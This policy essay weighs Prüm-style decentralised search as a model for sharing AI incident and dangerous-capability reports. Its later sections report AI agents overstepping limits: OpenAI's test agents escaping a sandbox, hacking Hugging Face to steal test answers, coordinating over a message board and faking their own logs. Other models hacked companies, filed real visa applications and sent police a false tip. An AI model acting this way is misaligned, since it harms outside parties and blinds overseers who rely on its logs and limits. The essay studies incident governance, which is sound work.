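# Prüm-style decentralised search as a model for sharing AI incident and dangerous-capability reports

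## What Prüm is and what AI reports it might connect

Prüm is an arrangement under which European police forces search one another's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records while each country keeps its own database. It is named after the German town where Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain signed a treaty on 27 May 2005. The seven states negotiated the treaty outside the European Union's framework but left it open to every member state. In June 2008 the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, brought the core of the treaty into EU law through two decisions. The treaty also covered armed sky marshals and joint patrols, but only the data searches are relevant here.

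The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) explains Prüm with the example of a fingerprint search. Police find a partial print at a crime scene, but it has no match in their own national database. They send it to other countries' databases for automatic comparison and learn only whether there is a match (a "hit" in older texts). If there is, they know which country to ask. Officials then share the name and case details in a second, manual step. Vehicle records are an exception because the registration details come back at once.

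The EU also has central systems, such as the Schengen Information System, a shared database that gives police and border guards immediate answers when they check for alerts on missing or wanted people. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)784* (2021) contrasts it with Prüm, which has no central database.

The European Parliament and Council updated the arrangement in March 2024 with the *Prüm II Regulation*, which adds facial images and, for countries that choose to take part, police records. It also replaces many of the country-to-country connections with a router, a central service that passes on queries and replies without holding the records. eu-LISA, the EU agency that manages the router, plans to start it in the second quarter of 2027, so practical experience of Prüm still comes from the older design.

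AI developers and governments also hold records that would be more useful if others could search them, and they also have reasons not to hand them over. Nobody seems to have proposed in print that they copy Prüm. Searches of the web and research preprints turned up no text that links Prüm to AI incident or capability reports.

The most similar proposals would gather reports in one place. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers share early information about risky capabilities through a clearinghouse. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, to which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance behind this exchange, according to the trade news site Channel Dive.

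The word "federated" also appears in this literature and can mislead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for a "federated" system of AI incident reporting in 2024, but defined this in a footnote as a centralised framework prescribed by a single authority. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, has something closer to Prüm in mind. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, in the hope that many companies and governments would collect and share such data. He writes that, eight years later, this has not happened as he hoped.

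### Incidents, near misses and capabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of such events. In one entry, someone used Google's Gemini app to make a fake image that reached the authorities. They suspended water activities and sent out searchers, so the harm was the disruption and the wasted effort.

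A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a hospital's AI system proposes ten times the right dose of a drug and a pharmacist notices in time.

Whether anyone records the pharmacist's catch as an AI incident depends on whose definition they follow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, while the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require actual harm. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly requires harm too. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same wording. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk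 industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. This is a serious gap for a search, because an empty answer may only mean that the other side never kept a record.

The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives this definition alongside the one for incidents. The hazard category is wider than near misses. For example, the OECD filed one news article under hazards because the article warned of AI-enabled attacks on banks, though it described no particular attack.

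A dangerous-capability report, by contrast, describes something a model can do that could enable serious harm, whether or not harm has occurred. For example, a developer's testers might find, before release, that a new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Their report would describe a dangerous capability even though no harm had occurred or nearly occurred.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses the term "capabilities of concern". Its *Progress Update* gives as examples offensive hacking, model autonomy, and the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. O'Brien and colleagues prefer "dual-use", since defenders can use some of the same skills. Timing matters more for these capabilities than for incidents, and Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes a recommendation that developers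 share early signs of such capabilities as soon as they find them, before deployment.

An incident or near miss has a date and usually a place, whereas a capability is a property of a model. The same capability may appear in a rival's model months later, with no event to connect the two models.

### Four questions a search might answer

Take an invented case. Developer A is testing the hacking skills of an AI agent, a model that acts by itself through software tools. The test environment should have no way out, but someone has misconfigured it and left a working route to the internet. The agent finds the route, enters a server that belongs to an outside company and carries on with its task there until A's staff notice and stop it. (Channel Dive mentions real incidents of this broad kind, with OpenAI and Anthropic models.)

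A's report is hard to classify. It is evidence of a capability, and it also describes an incident if the company suffered damage, or perhaps a near miss if the agent only looked around.

A now wants to know whether developer B, or any authority, has a similar record. B may have lost control of an agent in much the same way and described it in quite different words. An authority may hold a complaint from the company that owns the server, filed as ordinary hacking by persons unknown. A search across developers and countries could try to answer four questions:

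- Has anyone else seen this failure? If B has, the cause may lie in something that both firms use, or in a tendency that both models share, and A's misconfigured server is only part of the story. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how organisations handle reports of AI flaws, found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, even where their models could plausibly have the same weakness.
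- Has the same misuser appeared elsewhere? This would matter to A if a person had steered the agent, and it is the question closest to ordinary police work. Someone whom one developer bans can open an account with the next. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information on threats, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page records, and its progress update includes "potential threat actors" among the things they may share.
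- Has another model shown this capability? One model that can break out of a test environment and into a company is a problem for its developer. If three firms have such models, governments have a different problem, and less time. This is also the question where a bare yes gives most away, because it could tell A what B's unreleased model can do.
- Has someone already reported this event in another country? A, the owner of the server and the owner's customers may sit in three jurisdictions, each with its own reporting rules, and one event can then become three in the statistics. Even a single collection has this trouble. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so that later articles about an old incident can end up as separate entries.

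A yes with no further detail mostly answers the question about double reporting, but it is much less useful to someone who asks about a shared failure and wants to know what caused it and what B did about it.

The question about misusers has a parallel in network security. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a protocol that lets institutions find internet addresses that appear in the logs of at least a chosen number of them, which may indicate a common attacker. Other addresses stay hidden. Internet addresses are much easier to compare than A's account of what its agent did.

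All four questions differ somewhat from what governments usually mean by incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing incident reporting with information sharing, and slides by the Forum describe reporting as normally one-way, from industry to an authority, after the event. A Prüm-style search would be information sharing, though it would draw partly on records that companies had written for a regulator.

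### One database or many

The obvious alternative is a central database of reports that approved people can read. It would attract thieves because it could contain jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), unrepaired flaws, and accounts of what unreleased models can do. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that some flaws carry over from one model to another, which makes them riskier to report before a fix exists. A leak could therefore hurt firms that had reported nothing.

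The European Commission considered keeping some Prüm data in the central router but dropped the idea because member states had consistently and strongly opposed any central storage. They cited sovereignty and wanted to keep ownership of their data. They also insisted that a person authorise the release of identifying details after a match, rather than have them sent automatically. If governments that already share a legal order will not pool fingerprints, rival companies seem unlikely to volunteer reports on their best models. Governments could compel them by law but have hesitated to do so. McGregor thinks that collecting data which could increase the liabilities of powerful companies is a much harder political fight than collecting data on security flaws.

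Liability also deters the companies themselves from reporting. A written account of harm can help a plaintiff, and a court may order a company to produce it. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a jury trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other lawsuits pending. Decentralisation would only partly reduce this risk, because a court can also demand a record from the company's own files. A central copy adds readers and a second place to look, but much of the risk arises as soon as someone writes the report.

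One argument for a central database is that a search can't find problems nobody asks about. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. Nobody would query five developers about an incident that minor, but an analyst who could read everyone's reports might see agents from all five overstepping their instructions in the same way, thousands of times.

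*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines AI risk from insurers' perspective, concludes that incident reporting would ideally be centralised. Developers have detailed logs of their own failures but can't see anyone else's. Academic and nonprofit collections are broader but rely on public information, which is too limited for pricing insurance.

Another reason to create a coordination centre, according to Stanford CRFM, is that so many products contain general-purpose models, often without the public knowing, that a person who finds a flaw can hardly list everyone who should hear about it. A centre could pass the report on to people who would never have thought to search for it.

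*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security. This ranking shows support for sharing, but not for any particular design.

The EU has abandoned one decentralised design because of its cost and difficulty. In January 2016 the Commission proposed a decentralised system for finding out which member states had convicted a given non-EU citizen. By June 2017 it had switched to a central index. The Commission's *Analytical Supporting Document* (2017) explains that no mature technology could match pseudonymised fingerprints on the necessary scale. The decentralised system would also have cost €42.5 million to set up and €12.5 million a year to maintain, while the central one would have cost €17.4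 million to €26.3 million to set up and €3.6 million a year to maintain.

The Commission even argued that decentralised options were worse for privacy, because they spread personal data more widely and leave states with less control. That objection applies to the 2016 design, in which every country would have received a disguised copy of the others' indexes. It applies less to Prüm, where countries send each other queries but keep their own databases.

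Member states agreed to put identities in the central index but not convictions, because most wanted to decide for each request whether to answer. The index therefore shows which country to ask, and each country keeps its own records. AI developers and governments could consider the same compromise, but the index works because a convicted person has a name, a date of birth and ten fingerprints. Developer A's report is a few pages of prose about a misconfigured server, with no comparable identifiers to search for.

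## How a Prüm search runs, from query to named record

Suppose police in Vienna lift a partial fingerprint from a window after a burglary and find no match in Austria's own database. The Prüm II Regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/982* (2024), sets the rules for what they do next. The European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2026/1064* (2026), the Polish version of an implementing decision, added more detailed technical rules in June 2026. The search they describe will only be possible once the router starts operating.

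Computers can carry out every step of a Prüm search except four decisions that the regulation leaves to people: whether to search, whether a match is real, whether to ask for the identity behind it, and whether to release that identity.

### One fingerprint, step by step

An Austrian officer decides to run a search, which must belong to an individual case, meaning a single file about a crime, a missing person or unidentified remains. Austria's national contact point, the office that handles Prüm searches for the country, submits the print to the router. Austria can query every participating country or only some, and can include Europol, the EU's police agency, which stores biometric data from countries outside the EU. The router sends the query to all the chosen recipients at the same time.

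If Spain is one of the countries asked, a Spanish computer checks whether the print is good enough to compare. The European Commission's rules require the print to have enough detail to extract at least six minutiae, the points where the ridges end or fork. If the print is too poor, Spain reports that back. Otherwise Spain's system compares it with the records in its database and returns the result through the router, without waiting for a Spanish officer. Austria also gets an automatic notice when a search finds nothing.

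The European Parliament and Council of the EU strictly limited what these messages may contain. A request for a fingerprint search has only three items:

- the code of the country that is asking
- the date, time and number of the request
- the fingerprint data, with a reference number

A reply has only these:

- whether there were any matches
- the date, time and number of the request, and the same for the reply
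- the codes of both countries
- the reference numbers of the fingerprint data on both sides
- the matching fingerprint data

DNA messages have one extra field, which shows whether a profile comes from an identified or unknown person. Neither message has a field for a name, an account of the burglary or any other free text. At this point Spain knows that Austria is interested in a fingerprint, but not why.

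The last item in Spain's reply is the matching prints themselves, which an Austrian examiner needs to check the computer's results. This is important for anyone who wants to copy the system, because Prüm is often described as "hit/no-hit", which suggests that the reply is only a yes or no.

Austria can ask Spain for up to ten candidates, which Spain's system ranks by score. When the query is a partial print from a crime scene, Spain returns the available set of fingerprints for each candidate and marks the finger that scored best. Only one person left the print, so a full list of ten includes at least nine people who did not. If Austria asked all 25 other countries that the Commission lists, it could in principle receive 250 sets of prints. They would arrive without names, but they would still be biometric data, mostly about people who have nothing to do with the case.

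A qualified Austrian examiner now compares the prints by hand, because the computer may have matched prints from two different people. If the examiner confirms a match with one of the Spanish records, Austria can ask whose record it is.

To do this, Austria sends Spain a second message through the router. The message reports the confirmed match, describes the facts and names the offence, using a common EU table of offence categories. Spain first learns of the burglary from this message. The message also contains three codes, which identify Austria's original query, Spain's reply and the matching record. No other request has the same combination, so Spain can check that this one follows from an answer it gave.

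Someone in Spain then decides whether to release the core data, normally within 48 hours. If the record belongs to a known person, the core data are the person's names and aliases, date of birth, nationality, place and country of birth, and gender. Spain adds when and where its police took the prints and for what offence, along with the case number and the authority in charge, as far as it has these details.

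The Spanish record may itself be an unidentified print from another crime scene. Spain then has no name to release, and Austria gets only the details of the Spanish case. That can still be useful, since it links two unsolved crimes and the Austrian police learn whom to call.

The exchange under Prüm ends there. If the Austrian police want witness statements or the rest of the Spanish file, they have to make a separate request under a different EU directive.

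### Four kinds of search

Prüm handles DNA, vehicles and police records differently from fingerprints, and each procedure suggests a different way to connect AI reports.

DNA searches are the broadest. When a country first connects to the router, it compares every DNA profile in its database with every profile in the other countries' databases. Each pair of countries agrees on the timing and batch sizes, so these comparisons can be staggered. After the first comparison, each country regularly compares its new profiles with those databases, up to 500 per query. The European Parliament and Council explain that the first comparison should avoid gaps, since two old profiles might otherwise never be compared.

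The regulation also requires DNA searches to take place "in the framework of individual cases", which is an odd requirement for comparing whole databases. Presumably each profile counts as part of its own case file.

A DNA match can therefore connect two crimes that no investigator had thought to compare. It can also help the country whose database was searched, because both contact points learn of the match and either may confirm it and ask the other for core data. With fingerprints, only the country that ran the search can do this.

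An incident-sharing system for AI that worked the same way would compare all participating developers' logs with each other once, then check each new report against them as it came in. If developer A's agent escaped from its test environment and developer B had a similar report, each would learn of the other's report without having to ask. This would partly meet the objection that a search can't find problems nobody asks about, though the system would still find only pairs of reports that a computer could recognise as similar.

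Each fingerprint search starts from one case, and countries limit how many searches they accept. The Council of the EU's *Implementation of the provisions on information exchange of the “Prüm Decisions”* (2026) lists the current daily limits for comparing one full set of ten fingerprints with another. The limit is 100 searches between Austria and Germany and six between Belgium and Cyprus.

Under Prüm II, each country will set a daily search quota for every other country, with separate quotas for different types of search, such as comparing a full set of fingerprints with other full sets, or a crime-scene print with full sets. It may reject queries above the quota and give unused capacity to other countries. The stated purpose is to keep the systems from overloading.

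If AI developers adopted this design, A would search only when it had a particular incident to ask about. A daily limit of six searches could also make it hard for a rival to map everything in A's log.

Facial image searches work much like fingerprint searches, but the lists of candidates are longer. A reply to one photograph may contain up to 30 candidates. In exceptional cases the asking country can request 100, and it decides whether the case is exceptional.

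Vehicle searches are much simpler. They go through EUCARIS, the European Vehicle and Driving Licence Information System, which connects national systems directly, with no central component. Government authorities built it for their own use, according to the EUCARIS website. Countries also use it for other purposes; Cyprus, for example, connected to its mileage service in March 2026.

An officer enters a complete registration or chassis number and immediately receives the details of the vehicle and its owner. Nobody has to confirm a match or approve the release. This is probably easier to accept because a complete chassis number leaves little doubt about which vehicle it refers to.

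Some countries also allow searches by owner, but only for suspects and convicted people, and the officer must supply the first name, family name and date of birth. For a company, the name is enough. Draft rules for vehicle searches used both "family name" and "surname" for the same thing, so in January 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, recommended "family name" throughout (EDPS, 2026).

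The closest AI equivalent would be a lookup by exact identifier. A developer might enter a model's version number, or the email address of an account it had banned, and immediately get a fixed set of facts from any other developer with a record of it.

A country that joins the optional exchange of police records can search other participants' records only if it lets them search its own. Each country builds a separate index of suspects and convicted people for these searches, rather than opening its full files. The index can contain names, aliases, date of birth, nationality, country of birth and gender. EPRIS, the European Police Record Index System, searches these indexes.

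A query needs at least two of three items: first name, family name and date of birth. The European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1065 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish version of the technical rules, describes the steps:

1. An officer enters the query in a service that runs on the country's own computers.
2. This service replaces the names with coded strings, so that they don't travel in readable form, and sends the search through a central relay that Europol runs.
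3. Each country asked searches its own index automatically.
4. The results return through the relay, and the officer's own service puts them together into one answer.

Names are less reliable than fingerprints because people misspell them and many people share them. EPRIS therefore has a strict search, which looks for exact matches, and a tolerant one, which does not. In its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Decision on the automated search* (2026), the EDPS asked the Commission to define both searches, make clear who chooses between them and specify how to calculate the quality of a match.

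Under the final rules, the asking country chooses the type of search, and the answer must grade the match on each field, such as the date of birth, as well as overall. But the rules still give no formula and leave Europol to work out the search methods. They mention traffic lights and a table for mixing colours, so officers will apparently see good and bad matches in different colours.

An EPRIS reply discloses less than a fingerprint reply. It contains the number of matches and, for the ten best from each country, a reference number and the match quality, but not the matching record. If a search finds more than 100 matches in an index, the officer gets only a message from that index that there are too many candidates, and has to narrow the query.

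The officer then picks the matches worth pursuing and sends a reasoned request through SIENA, Europol's secure messaging system. The other country decides whether to share anything. It must handle the request "without delay", but there is no 48-hour limit and no standard set of core data.

AI reports are mostly text, so this version may look the most familiar to developers. Each developer would keep its full reports to itself and maintain an index with a few standard fields, perhaps the type of failure, the kind of model and the month. Membership would be voluntary, but a developer that refused to answer searches could not run searches of its own.

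### What already runs and what has to wait

DNA, fingerprint and vehicle searches already run under the 2008 decisions. For DNA and fingerprints, countries connect in pairs, and the number of connections varies widely by country, according to the Council of the EU's February 2026 overview. It lists Austria as exchanging fingerprint data with 28 countries, including Norway and the United Kingdom, and Ireland and Italy with three each.

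Some connections also work in only one direction. Belgium can send fingerprint queries to ten countries and answer theirs, but it only answers queries from 13 others. For terrorism cases, it has two-way exchange with 20 member states.

This older network is still growing while its replacement is being built. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision on the determination of the date* (June 2026) concerns when member states may start supplying fingerprint data to Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Denmark takes part in the existing exchange but is not bound by Prüm II.

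Several parts of the search from Vienna will not be available until the router starts operating, including the single query to many countries, the standard list of core data and the 48-hour limit for sending that data. Until then, a country with a confirmed match has to request the name separately, without the new deadline. Searches of facial images also depend on the router, and countries have two years from its start to make their images available. EPRIS has a separate start date, which the Commission can set once Europol has tested the system successfully.

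The lack of results from the official EPRIS system limits the comparison with AI reports, because EPRIS is the system that works on text.

### Possible counterparts for AI reports

The table pairs the main parts of a Prüm search with things that AI developers have or could create. The pairings are hypotheses.

| Part of a Prüm search | What it does | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| National database | Keeps the full records under one country's control | A developer's incident log |
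| DNA profile | Gives computers a short, standard code to compare | A structured incident description with fixed fields |
| Reference number | Points to a record without naming anyone | A random number for each report |
| National contact point | Sends and receives searches for a country | A designated safety officer at each developer or authority |
| Qualified examiner | Confirms or rejects the computer's match | An engineer who compares the two descriptions |
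| Statement of facts and offence | Explains why the asking country wants the identity | A short account of the incident and how serious it was |
| Daily search limit | Keeps one country from overloading another's system | A cap on the questions one developer may put to another |
| Core data | Identifies the person or case behind a confirmed match | A redacted report |

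## The records: who holds AI incident and capability reports

Police forces built fingerprint databases to solve crimes at home, long before Prüm connected them. DNA databases are a partial exception, because the 2008 decisions oblige every member state to keep one. A Prüm-style search system for AI would also need participants who already keep records for their own purposes. The events of 2026 suggest that AI developers keep a great deal of data but turn little of it into searchable reports.

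### What developers, authorities and others keep

Developers hold the most detailed records. They log what their agents do in tests, and many also collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on a model's flaws. These serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, but nobody has labelled them as incidents.

A search can miss an incident that nobody has labelled. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 a model Anthropic was testing sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which Anthropic noticed in late September and reported to the police in early October. If another developer had asked in August whether Anthropic's models had ever contacted the police during a test, Anthropic would honestly have answered no, although the evidence was presumably in its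 logs. A fingerprint database doesn't have this problem, because an officer has taken, labelled and filed each print before anyone searches for it.

Authorities hold what the law requires developers to report, which so far is little. A report under California's SB 53 must include the incident's date and nature and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, but the list doesn't include other developers or foreign governments. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. Instead, the state's emergency office will write a yearly summary for the governor and legislature without naming anyone, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

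Public collections are the easiest to search, and they are growing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But these databases rely mainly on news and other public reports (CSET, 2025), and the OECD monitor also works from news, so they will rarely include a near miss inside a company. Since anyone can already search them, connecting them to a confidential network would add little.

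Evaluators test models for developers or governments, and their records may be more useful because they often cover models from several firms. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If its contracts allowed it, an evaluator in the network could tell one developer that a failure was common without naming the other firms.

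There is no comparable repository for reports on dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers them, but details of how developers use it are unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The law might require incident reports from developers who do not write them for their own use. The table compares the main rules in the EU and the United States. "Capability alone" means a finding that a model can do something dangerous, when no incident has occurred.

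| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use | Capability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A "serious incident" with a high-risk system | 15 days at most, less in the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority | No | Only systems on the market | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | A "serious incident" with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Disputed | No |
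| California, SB 53 (in force) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in an emergency | Only dangerous deception | Yes, if the event meets the trigger | No, but developers send summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | As in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | As in California | As in California | No |
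| White House demand of 9 October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Federal government, through a process still in preparation | Not stated | Yes, in practice | Not stated |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | An agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's controls | Voluntary | Three federal agencies | Yes | Yes | No |

Both EU duties depend on the term "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights.

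Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It will not produce any reports for at least a year, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 55 matters more here because it covers the most powerful general-purpose models. It requires their developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It is the closest entry in the table to Prüm's rule on DNA databases, since developers must keep the record as well as send it. But it covers only serious incidents, and whether it applies to a developer's internal tests is disputed. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue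 the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

Late amendments to California's law limited some categories to events "that actually result in harm" and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

SB 53 does create one record that resembles a capability report. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena see this kind of information as especially relevant to national security and criticise some state laws for restricting whom a state may share it with.

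*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California but shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

The federal process is broader and has much less legal force. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents that involve their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the task force called this "not optional" but mentioned no penalties. The following week the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. It met again on 12 November and discussed standards for incident reports but adopted no rule, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act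 Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on Reuters.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance with a much clearer definition. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set up, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies define near misses separately and offer channels for reporting both. Hoefer notes that a case is not primarily a control incident if an outsider has manipulated the agent, for example with hidden instructions. The definition would therefore help more with questions about shared failures than with checking whether the same misuser has appeared elsewhere.

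Developer A's escaped agent shows how much the rules differ. A would probably not have to report the escape in California. In the EU, its lawyers could argue either way about whether it had to report. Under the federal guidance, the escape would fairly clearly be a control incident, but reporting it would be voluntary.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that most reporting duties there come from older regulations and fall on businesses that use AI rather than on those that build the models.

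### The Hugging Face case

The best test of these rules so far came in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

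On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking skills in a closed test environment, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, as far as anyone knows without a human telling them to.

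So for some days, two companies each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face knew about an intrusion by an unidentified agent, and OpenAI had the logs of a test that had gone wrong. Prüm's DNA searches exist to connect pairs of records like these. But a network open only to the developers of the most powerful models might have left out Hugging Face, the victim.

OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report describes how about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Unlike a burglar, who can't edit the police fingerprint database, an AI agent may be able to tamper with the log that a developer would later search.

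The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. Another developer with a similar problem would particularly want to know about the repairs.

California's government decided that the law did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as catastrophic. The only remaining ground for requiring a report was the exception for a model that deceives its developer, which has conditions on the purpose of the test and on catastrophic risk.

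Arnold and Llerena think each of these conditions is debatable. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading seems closer to the wording, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties.

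They also find the rule circular. The state needs facts about an incident to judge whether it involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe, but receives those facts only if the developer has already decided that the incident did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant committee of the state assembly, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If an authority joined a search network with only its SB 53 reports, there might be very little to search.

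OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident, though it is less clear whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

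According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and then opened an investigation. However, on 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic were still only planned. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), by the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they have learned with others.

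### Similar events at other developers

After OpenAI's announcement, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

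In October Anthropic added a stranger case. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer describes. It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October.

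The publicity about Hugging Face seems to have prompted developers across the industry to search their data for escaped agents. Developers with no such incidents on file found them. The evidence had survived, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a search network, but the episode also suggests that a network which searches only finished reports would miss a lot. In Prüm, a Spanish computer can answer an Austrian query within moments because it already has records to compare. An AI developer might first have to search months of raw logs for something nobody had looked for before.

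Even after developers find an incident, they decide how soon to tell anyone. OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It then emailed a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google told the public about the Gemini hacks after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta, who describe both cases, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws.

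A lack of reports from a developer is also weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and warned against concluding that Google, Meta and others had had none. Google and Meta both confirmed cases within months.

### Why the federation did not form

McGregor thinks companies have not built and shared the collections he hoped for mostly because of lawsuits. A plaintiff has to show harm to win damages, and an incident report is by definition an account of harm, so the companies that understand a failure best have the strongest reason not to write it down. He mentions the chatbot company Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI.

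Hoefer makes a similar point about the new federal guidance, which calls for developers to reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root causes. A thorough report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. OpenAI already faces this risk, since California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face hack.

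This is perhaps the biggest difference between AI reports and police records. A Spanish fingerprint record may incriminate a burglar, but it does not incriminate the Spanish police. Developer A's report is about A's own mistake, and a match could draw attention to it. (What a developer might owe after it answers a query is a further problem.)

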